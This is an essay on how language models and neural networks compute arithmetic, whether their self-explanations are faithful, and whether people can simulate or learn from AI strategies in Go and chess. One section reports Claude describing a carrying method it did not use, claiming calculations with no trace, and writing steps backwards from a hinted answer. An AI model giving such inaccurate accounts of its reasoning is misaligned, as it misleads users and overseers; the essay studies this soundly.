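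When the smaller Llama model computes 226 − 68, one unit becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other units respond to even numbers, or to particular remainders. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and the model answers 158 because many units raise its score. About 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough for accurate answers, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a type of heuristic that a person would recognise.

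The researchers then switched off all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on sums to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. This fits the idea that Llama adds with a bag of heuristics, since the remaining heuristics still support the right answer. Llama's mistakes also fit this idea. No fewer heuristics applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

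The two papers share GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their disagreement cannot come only from a difference in models. Much of it arises because Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how a model stores a number, while Nikankin and colleagues started with single units. A unit that responds to even numbers is a heuristic, but it also reads the part of the stored number that repeats with a period of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the important units in GPT-J as mixtures of waves at the four periods, and these descriptions preserved roughly 75% of the real units' performance.

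Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did much to connect the two accounts. They found 28 units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Switching off these units cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each unit pushes in a fixed direction on its group's circle, and pushes harder when it is more active. The group's combined push points to the angle for the total.

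Units in Llama can also multiply two signals, which ordinary units cannot. In one unit of the period-5 group, one signal is strong when the starting number is a multiple of 5, and the other is strong when the number being added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this unit follows a narrow rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe, but it works with the rest of its group to add angles.

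So the accounts mostly describe different levels of the same process, though some disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues accept the waves but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. The Claude study partly supports this view, because it found features that waves cannot describe, such as one for totals that start with a 9. Another open question is how orderly a collection of rules must be to count as an algorithm. The rules in Llama's 28 units seem orderly enough to me, but the experiments do not settle whether the same is true of a whole model.

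Feucht and colleagues also tested Llama on a kind of clock arithmetic, with questions such as which month comes six months after August. Although Llama stores the months in a circle, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model output 14, or occasionally 114. Llama follows the same general plan as a person who adds the hours on a clock and then subtracts 12, though its steps are very different. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the work by Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers are based, suggests that training favours reusing ordinary addition in this way because a model has a limited number of parameters.

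The last step is also where Llama tends to fail. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama is always right when the total is 12 or less, but its accuracy across totals up to 96 is 36.3%. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama gave a wrong answer, it had often still computed the correct total. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it could reach 30 and then name the wrong month. The researchers did not work out how the model gets from the total to the month, and they had to strengthen the circles tenfold to steer its answers reliably.

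### The schoolbook explanation

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method gives the correct sum, but it is not the one the researchers had found the model using. They also traced how the model produced 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, in case it had changed its method there, and found the same features active.

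Training on human text makes this answer likely. A model learns to explain addition by predicting what people write about it, and people who explain how to add 36 and 59 usually write about carrying. But it learns to add by being trained to produce the right total, by any method. This kind of training doesn't compare the explanation with the activations that produced the total. A truthful explanation, which would describe estimating a total near 92 and finding a last digit of 5, might even increase the training error, since few worked examples look like that. So we don't need to assume that the model was hiding its method.

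A model may still be able to report its method correctly, because attention lets later forward passes use activations from earlier in the text, including those from when the model computed the sum. But nothing in training seems to teach it to use those activations to describe its method.

Explanations that a model writes before its answer can be more accurate than those it writes afterwards. Anthropic describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where Claude wrote out its steps and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. All three explanations might look equally convincing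 to a reader.

Jack Lindsey tested self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025. He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, so some self-reports depend on the model's activations. But the model usually failed, and naming an injected concept is a different task from describing the steps of a calculation, which is harder to check.

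### People misreport their methods too

Adults also add in more than one way. Most know 6 + 9 by heart. For 36 + 59, some carry the 1, while others add 60 and take 1 away. Most would reject 195 as the answer at a glance because it is far too big. Someone who thinks "a bit over 90, and it ends in 5" is using the same general strategy as Claude, although nothing suggests that her brain uses the same features.

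*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the best-known case for distrusting people's accounts of their own thinking. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they had chosen on quality. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the processes behind their judgements, and instead give whatever reason seems plausible in their culture.

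Other psychologists thought this went too far. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can report quite well what they are attending to, especially if they speak while they work. They do much worse when they have to name a cause they never paid attention to, as in the stocking experiment. Column addition is the kind of task people can report quite well, because a person who carries a 1 in her head has to keep it in mind.

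People can also do arithmetic without noticing how they do it. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave schoolchildren problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Most of the children began answering too fast to have added and subtracted, but still said they had done both. They reported the shortcut only later. The researchers used response times to tell the method the children used from the one they described, much as Lindsey and colleagues used a language model's features.

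People and models can both produce a fluent explanation from general knowledge of how such things are done. Claude's wrong explanation is therefore no evidence that it cannot really add, any more than the children's was. But the comparison is weaker for ordinary column addition, because a child learns the steps and the words for them together, from a teacher who says "carry the 1" while demonstrating it, and at first the child uses those words to work through the steps. Claude learned the words from other people's explanations, but it learned to add from its own errors during training. Its wrong report is therefore an expected result of its training, whereas a person who says they just carried a 1 is usually right.

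The model's description matches its computation more closely if it writes out the column addition before it answers. Later forward passes can use the written 15 and the carried 1, so those steps can affect the total, but the text still does not show how the model got the 15.

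## Could a person carry out a network's computation, and would that be understanding it?

A person with all of a model's parameters could in principle do a forward pass with pencil and paper, since it is only arithmetic. How long it would take depends on the size of the network and on whether anyone has found a shorter description of what it does.

### From thousands of years to half an hour

A dense language model uses every parameter to produce every token. Each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 4,400 years per token. She would also have to process the question, so if it were ten tokens long, she would work for about 44,000 years to get the first token of the answer. One second per operation is optimistic,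 since the numbers have several digits.

The network that learned addition on a 113-hour dial is tiny by comparison. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues chose for it imply about 226,000 parameters. Two operations per parameter would make 452,000, but she has to apply some of the attention weights three times, once for each of the two numbers and once for the equals sign, so the total is about 555,000. Working eight hours a day, she would need 19 days to add 50 and 80.

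Now suppose she has the recovered formula and a printed table of sines and cosines. At each of the five frequencies, she combines the two numbers in six operations and scores each of the 113 candidate answers, using three operations per candidate. She then adds up each candidate's five scores. The whole calculation takes about 2,200 operations.

| What she works through | Operations | Time at one a second |
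|---|---|---|
| One token from a 70-billion-parameter model | 140 billion | 4,400 years |
| One sum in the clock-arithmetic network | 555,000 | 6.4 days without a break |
| The same sum with the recovered formula | 2,200 | 36 minutes |
| Adding, then subtracting 113 | 2 | 2 seconds |

The last row describes a different method that gives the same answers, so it doesn't count as using the network's method. Following the formula does count, at least for the general plan, but the formula doesn't specify how the layer of 512 units combines the two numbers, which researchers still dispute.

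A network can be described briefly only if it does something regular. Earlier in its training, the same network had as many parameters but had only memorised about 3,800 sums, and no description much shorter than the full list would have covered them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper from 2025, notes that the shift from memorising to generalising usually comes with a drop in a network's internal complexity. So the change that let the network solve sums it had never seen also made its method short enough for a person to use.

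### How much fits in a head

The formula would still be very hard to use without paper. After the first frequency she would have 113 scores to remember while she worked out the next 113.

In 1956, George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* summarises a 2001 review by Nelson Cowan, who argued that the limit is nearer four, give or take one, when people cannot group the items or use long-term memory. What counts as one item depends on what a person already knows, so learning can put more into each item even if the number of items stays the same. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse a list remembered about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned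 pair of words.

Deliberate thought also goes largely one step at a time. When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, their second response comes late. Harold Pashler reviewed such experiments in 1994 and concluded that people usually can't choose the second response until they have chosen the first. By contrast, all 512 units in a layer of the clock network update together, and each layer of a large language model updates thousands of activations for every token.

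Some strategies use this width. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied a model that has to work out which of two places can be reached from a starting point along one-way streets. A model that writes a chain of thought has to name one place at a time, and it may have to go back if it picks a bad street. With Coconut, a method some of the same researchers introduced in 2024, the model instead feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as its next input, without first turning it into a token. Researchers call this list a continuous thought.

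Suppose every place has its own list of numbers, u. Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with just two layers can make its thought after c steps equal to

thought = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ) / √m

where the sum covers all m places that lie within c steps of the start. At each step the model looks up every street that leaves any of these places and adds the places at the other end. Dividing by √m only keeps the list at a constant length. To answer, the model checks which of the two candidates is present in the mixture. This takes as many steps as the longest route in the map, while the best known method for written thoughts takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places. Nobody has proved that written thoughts need that many.

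The researchers also trained such a model from scratch on problems that took three or four steps, and it was almost always right. The same small model with written thoughts solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer version solved 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The training examples showed only the correct route, yet the continuous thoughts also contained places on other routes. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) attributes this to a limit on how strongly the model learns to follow local connections, which keeps it from settling on one route too early. Both papers study small models on an artificial task, so they show that a network can learn to search this way but not how often large models do.

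A person can easily follow the same strategy on a paper map by shading every place she can reach, then every place she can reach from those, and so on. In her head, she would soon have too many places to remember. If every place leads to two new ones, seven places are within two steps of the start and fifteen within three. The model stores all fifteen in a single list of 768 numbers, the same length it uses for one place.

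### A trained exception

People can learn to run some unfamiliar procedures in their heads, and the mental abacus is one of the best-studied cases. Each rod of a Japanese abacus has one bead above a bar, worth 5, and four beads below it, worth 1 each. The upper bead and two lower ones represent 7. To add 8, the user adds a lower bead on the next rod, where it is worth 10, and takes away two lower beads on the first, leaving 15. With enough practice, users can move the beads of an imagined abacus instead.

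Mental calculation can be extremely fast. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* gives the example of Priyanshi Somani, who won the overall title at the Mental Calculation World Cup in 2010. The addition round alone had ten problems, each with ten ten-digit numbers, to finish in under three minutes, which is more than five digits a second. At this speed, even if every operation involved only one digit, a person would still need about 800 years to compute one token from the 70-billion-parameter model.

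Michael Frank and David Barner (2012) studied pupils in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the mental abacus is taught in a three-year after-school course. They wanted to know how anyone could picture so many beads when visual memory usually holds only about four items. The pupils added numbers while a second task kept their speech or their fingers busy. Talking disturbed them much less than it disturbed untrained people, which suggests that they were not adding in words. They could generally manage about three or four columns. Frank and Barner concluded that the pupils stored each column as one item that included the positions of its beads. The mental abacus therefore seems to stay within the memory limit by storing a whole digit as one item.

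Other evidence also suggests that abacus users change the form in which they hold a number. *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains* describes a study by Hatano and colleagues of 54 abacus operators at five levels of skill. As skill increased, a verbal task disturbed the operators' memory for digits less and a visual task disturbed it more. James Stigler found in 1984 that Taiwanese children trained on the abacus often gave answers that were off by exactly 5 in one column, as if they had misplaced a single upper bead. These errors are good evidence that the children were going through the steps of an abacus and not just doing ordinary sums faster.

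Many users also move their fingers as if pushing beads. *A Feel for Numbers* reports that in earlier experiments, drumming with the fingers made most users calculate worse, though not the most advanced. A more recent study found that advanced learners did worse too, so it isn't clear that skill removes the need for movement. It is also unclear how far the column limit applies to experts, who often calculate with numbers of more than ten digits, according to *Abacus in the Brain*. They may group several columns into one item, or finish with some columns before they need the others.

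These pupils come close to strong equivalence with the abacus, because they use the same representation and go through the same steps. But the abacus is a favourable case, since people designed it for human hands and eyes, while a network's method has to suit only the network's own arithmetic. The abacus also has a narrow range. *Iconic Mathematics* points out that it is poorly suited to powers and logarithms and cannot handle algebra. People might be able to learn the five hands of the clock network as images, since five is only slightly above the limit, but the abacus gives no evidence that they could picture 113 running totals.

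### Guessing the next token

A person could also practise a network's task, rather than copy its steps, to see whether practice alone brings her to the same level. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). Sixty people played a game in which they read a text from the web, guessed the next token, saw the right one, and guessed again. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, then a leading model, got 56% right on the same texts. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every player.

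Seven of the players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours. Their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%, so they gained little from practice, though five hours is short compared with three years of abacus lessons.

The game was also awkward for people because tokens are often fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though it is hard to say how much of that came from fairer tokens and how much from removing rare names, which models predict better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly suggests that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do. In a second game, 54 people judged how likely one token was compared with another. They did worse than GPT-2 small, but Shlegeris and colleagues think this was probably partly because people find it hard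 to estimate probabilities well.

People at that time wrote far more coherent text than these small models. Writing coherently requires finding only one reasonable continuation, but predicting well requires weighing all the plausible ones. Neither game tested how people arrived at their answers, so the results show that people could not match even the outputs of small models from 2019 to 2021, but not whether people could learn the models' methods.

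### Running a method without understanding it

Interpretability researchers have sometimes treated the ability to work through a model's calculations as a kind of understanding. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considers simulatability, the ability to do this in reasonable time, as a test of whether a person fully understands the model. Simulatability depends on the length of the calculation as well as the size of the model. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but any one case may pass through only ten of them.

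Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human thought confine disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. People can disagree about whether 36 minutes is reasonable, but 4,400 years is clearly too long. He also concludes, contrary to what many of his colleagues expected, that simple types of model are not always easy to simulate. A linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree can be harder to work through than a compact neural network.

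But a person can go through every step without knowing what the steps achieve. The woman who spends 19 days on the clock network's parameters ends up with 113 scores, the highest of which is for the number 17. If nobody has told her what the network is for, she may not know that she has been adding. She could repeat the exercise with other inputs and look for patterns in her results, which is roughly what Nanda and colleagues did by computer. Her understanding would then come from the search for patterns, regardless of whether she or a machine had done the multiplications.

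John Searle's Chinese room, from his paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is the best-known thought experiment about following steps without understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it specifies, which the people outside read as sensible answers. Searle argued that the man does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

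According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the slips of paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Others replied that the room lacks a connection to the world, so the program should control a robot with cameras and limbs. Another reply was that the program should simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker, cell by cell. Searle thought a man could follow the instructions in either case without understanding Chinese.

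Daniel Dennett objected that the story is persuasive because it leaves out the size of the program. The operation counts support his point about size. Nobody could memorise 70 billion parameters, and if all of the roughly eight billion people alive shared the work for one token, each would have to do about 17 operations. Intuitions about a man with a book may be a poor guide to a computation that large.

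This is a good reason to doubt Searle's conclusion about computers, but even on the systems reply, the man knows no Chinese, and the understanding lies elsewhere. He also doesn't understand the method he is following. That is separate from knowing the language, since someone could understand exactly how a translation program works without speaking either language. Both sides of the debate agree that the person carrying out a network's steps wouldn't understand it just by doing so.

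### Understanding a method without running it

Philosophers of science met a similar problem with computer simulations, which no scientist can check line by line. Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the steps that matter for knowing the result. It is essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could never know them all. The clock network's method was opaque to everyone before researchers recovered it, and it is much less so now. A forward pass through a 70-billion-parameter model is essentially opaque if every multiplication matters, because no one lives long enough to follow them all. If only the general pattern matters, a person may be able to learn it. Humphreys's definition does not by itself determine which steps matter.

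Henk de Regt, who developed his view with Dennis Dieks in 2005 and in a 2017 book, holds that a theory is intelligible to a scientist if she can recognise its typical consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can work out that heating it in a closed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. She needs no numbers for this, and she could not follow the path of each molecule.

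The pizza method for clock arithmetic passes this test. Someone who knows that it uses halfway points can tell, without working out any sums, that a network with only one hand will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other. A person who had carried out half a million operations on one pair of numbers would have no reason to expect this failure. The search with continuous thoughts also passes. A reader can see why it needs fewer steps on a map with many branches, although she could never hold the mixture of places in her head.

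De Regt's test seems more useful for AI than Lipton's, since people mostly want to know what a model will do in cases they have not tried. It also makes understanding depend on the person. A theory that is intelligible to a physicist may not be to a chemist, and a method that uses waves is easier to understand for someone used to waves. A network can therefore seem less strange as researchers gain experience, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

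Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that real understanding requires a compact description, and they doubt that one can be found for most networks that do impressive things. Researchers can define a network that recognises objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, yet nobody feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. People have tried for centuries to explain in books how to play Go well, with limited success, and any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a great deal.

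They think that recognising objects is more like Go, because most of what a network needs to know comes from a complicated world. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no one could derive these facts from a principle. They note that researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions. A complete description is useless if it is as long as what it describes. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story in which mapmakers produce a map as large as their empire, and later generations find it useless.

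Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a network can be summed up the way temperature sums up a gas. Temperature works, they argue, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, whereas every cell in a brain may be different and carry traces of its whole history. They recommend studying how a network learns instead, since the rules of training are short. That gives a person real understanding of why networks end up with their abilities, but Nanda and colleagues could not have learned from it which five frequencies their network used.

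Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger against a short description of everything a network can do than against a description of one ability. Researchers have a partial account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, though the same model also stores facts about balloons and a vast number of other things. Lillicrap and Kording allow that an incomplete model of how the brain controls eye movements could be useful for predicting them. Experiments, rather than their argument, will have to show how much of a language model consists of regular methods and how much is a mass of separate facts.

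### Do people who can follow a model notice its mistakes?

Researchers now often use "simulatability" to mean a person's ability to predict a model's outputs, whether or not she goes through its steps. Someone with this ability might also be expected to notice when the model goes wrong. Testing whether an explanation improves people's predictions is practical, and more demanding than asking whether they like it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five methods of explanation and found clear improvements in only two cases, one of them limited to data in tables. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it would help them. Some researchers have since replaced the people with language models, which are cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict correctly without using the explanation, in which case their predictions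 are no evidence that it helped.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the link between prediction and error-spotting in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that multiplied each property of a flat by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some saw a model that used two properties, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of the participants could see the amounts, and for the other half the model was a black box. Everyone saw the same flats, and the predictions were the same in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

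People who saw the amounts in the two-property model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight amounts were the worst, even compared with people who saw none. This may be partly because two properties fit easily in working memory and eight do not, although the experiments did not measure memory.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the amounts were less likely to correct this error than people who could not, even though they could see its cause. The version that used only two properties of each flat was simple enough to work out by hand, but being able to simulate the model did not make people better at judging it. The researchers found the same effect when they scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

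Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had drawn attention away from the flat. In one experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they knew there was a model. Those who then saw the amounts were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In another experiment, some people saw a note that the flat was unusual, and the harm from seeing the amounts almost disappeared. The note contained no new information about the model. To see that the price was wrong, people had to know that a third bathroom adds little to a home with one bedroom.

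## Have people learned strategies that AI systems discovered?

People designed the mental abacus and teach it to others, but a strategy that a neural network finds comes without a teacher and often without stated reasons. Players of the board game Go have had longer than most people to learn such strategies. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and Go players have studied its moves and those of its successors ever since.

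The most famous of these moves is the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though players learn from childhood to make one only on the third or fourth. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo had put the chance of a person choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver, who recalled that players thought the operator might have made a mistake and says that they now consider the move reasonable.

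Silver also describes how a later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go over 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the joseki, the corner patterns that people had refined over many centuries, and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. According to Silver, these new patterns have become standard in top competitions.

Silver worked on these programs, but studies of human games also suggest that people learned from them. *Hybrid social learning* describes an analysis of 300 years of matches, in which human players agreed more and more often with an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such an algorithm became available to the public. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It improved by more than half a percentage point within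 a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the AI programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, rather than something else such as the game's new popularity. However, military service may also have left the soldiers less time to practise.

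A player could agree with a program more often just by memorising its openings. In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues examined whether players were also trying new things. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that they found more innovation in openings between 2018 and 2021, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. This is consistent with players having learned something more general than a list of moves, but it doesn't show what they learned.

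Players did not come close to the programs' strength. No person has been rated above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts match results, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player rated that far below an opponent should win about one game in 1,600. People learned at most a small part of what makes the programs strong.

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Go players learned by watching what the programs did. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started instead from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and then teach those ideas to some of the world's best players.

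AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. In any position, the search produces a line of moves that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer, which means a list of multipliers, one for each unit. Multiplying every activation by its multiplier and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They looked for multipliers v that make this score higher all along the preferred line:

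v · (activations at step t of the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations at step t of the rejected line), for every step t

If a layer had only three units, their activations might be 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 1, 5 and 3 on the rejected one. The multipliers 1, 0 and 0 would then meet the condition, because they give scores of 2 and 1. The multipliers 0, 0 and 1 would fail, with scores of 1 and 3, but they could describe something that AlphaZero's plan avoids. The real layer had 16,384 units, so many lists of multipliers would meet the condition. The researchers favour lists that are mostly zeros because they think of a concept as a small unit of knowledge.

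This produced far too many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

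The researchers then checked the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through its network, and extracted a set of basic patterns of activation from each. A concept counted as new if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This test removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of concepts passed both tests. A concept that passed the novelty test is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a person may still have had the idea before.

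### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. Chess students often learn this way, from sets of puzzles on a common theme.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. It ends up where the grandmaster put it, but the pawn on h6 now leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White comes out better after this trade, but would be lost if the pawn weren't on h6.

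In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but warn that this description may be incomplete. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

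All four players scored higher after the study phase:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The paper reports that the fourth player gained six percentage points, which would match a final score of 7 out of 16, or 44%. Either way, this player solved only one more puzzle than before. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases, but the middle phase repeated the puzzles from the first. Each score in the table is based on at most 12 to 16 puzzles.

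The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues list overthinking, harder puzzles and concepts that are hard to teach as possible reasons for the poor results. Each phase had only about four puzzles per concept, so a score could also fall by chance. The researchers have not released each player's answers because of privacy, so outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart.

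On average, the players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance, of 0.12, which seems too small. If scores changed by whole puzzles, rising on eight concepts, staying level on three and falling on two, for a total gain of 11, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, not seven times, so the evidence for any improvement is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

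The paper also doesn't describe a control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. Such a group would show how much the players improved just from practicing this kind of puzzle. The researchers did make a similar comparison when the student was a network, by teaching it with random positions. They had good reasons not to do the same with people, since very few players are this strong and each puzzle takes a lot of their time.

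The scoring adds another difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is usually a good standard, because AlphaZero is stronger than any person, but a player may also match it more often by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for hidden ideas routinely, so a few odd examples should affect them less than they would affect weaker players. The reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the question. The paper describes no puzzles in which the ordinary move was best, which would have helped because a player who had only learned to expect strange moves would get them wrong.

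Schut and colleagues call their human study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right. The study shows that world-class players can find more of AlphaZero's moves after seeing some examples, and suggests that the players learned ideas from those examples.

### A strategy that outlived its teachers

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on a much simpler task, with the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked. In it, 1,155 people recruited online played a game on maps of 12 locations joined by 30 one-way links. Players won or lost points by following links, and made ten moves per map. They could see only the links leaving their current location and those they had already seen.

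A player who always takes the best immediate reward can collect 200 points on each of ten moves, or 2,000 in total. But the links worth 400 points are in a part of the map that players can reach only by taking at least three losses of 50. A player who takes those losses at once has seven moves left and can score 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few of them to find this strategy.

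The researchers divided the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and all other players were human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. The learner watched a replay of that player's moves on a map, repeated them, and then tried the same map alone. After four maps like this, the learner played four new ones, which became the lessons for the next generation. People knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

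The machine player was a small neural network, with 15 units in each hidden layer. It saw only the links leaving the current point and did no explicit planning. Its advantage was practice, since it could train on 1,000 maps in about the time people took to play six. It first learned the greedy strategy and only later switched to accepting losses. A person with far more time might have made the same discovery.

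In the human-only populations, one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to learn from. The strategy spread to people in all 15 of these populations. It lasted through every later generation in nine of them and died out in the other six.

The benefit over people at the same stage in the human-only populations also shrank, from about 405 points per map in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last. Some people evidently failed to learn the strategy or to show it clearly to the next generation. Still, the last learners were four steps away from any machine, so their remaining advantage reached them through other people.

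When asked, about 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation wrote that they had accepted losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the human-only populations wrote this, except in the one where someone had discovered the strategy. The next generation didn't see these notes, so people had to work out the idea from the moves. Together with the new maps, this is strong evidence that many people learned a general rule. But the share who stated the rule is not an exact measure of how many understood it. Others may have known it without mentioning it, or copied a habit of taking losses that they couldn't explain.

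### Why the influence lasted this time

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an earlier study, published in 2022 by some of the same researchers, as the first controlled experiment in which people learned socially from AI. People imitated the algorithm's solutions, which performed better but went against intuition. However, later learners did not adopt the better strategy, and the effect soon faded. In the 2022 paper, Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that human bias may stop people from preserving an algorithm's solutions.

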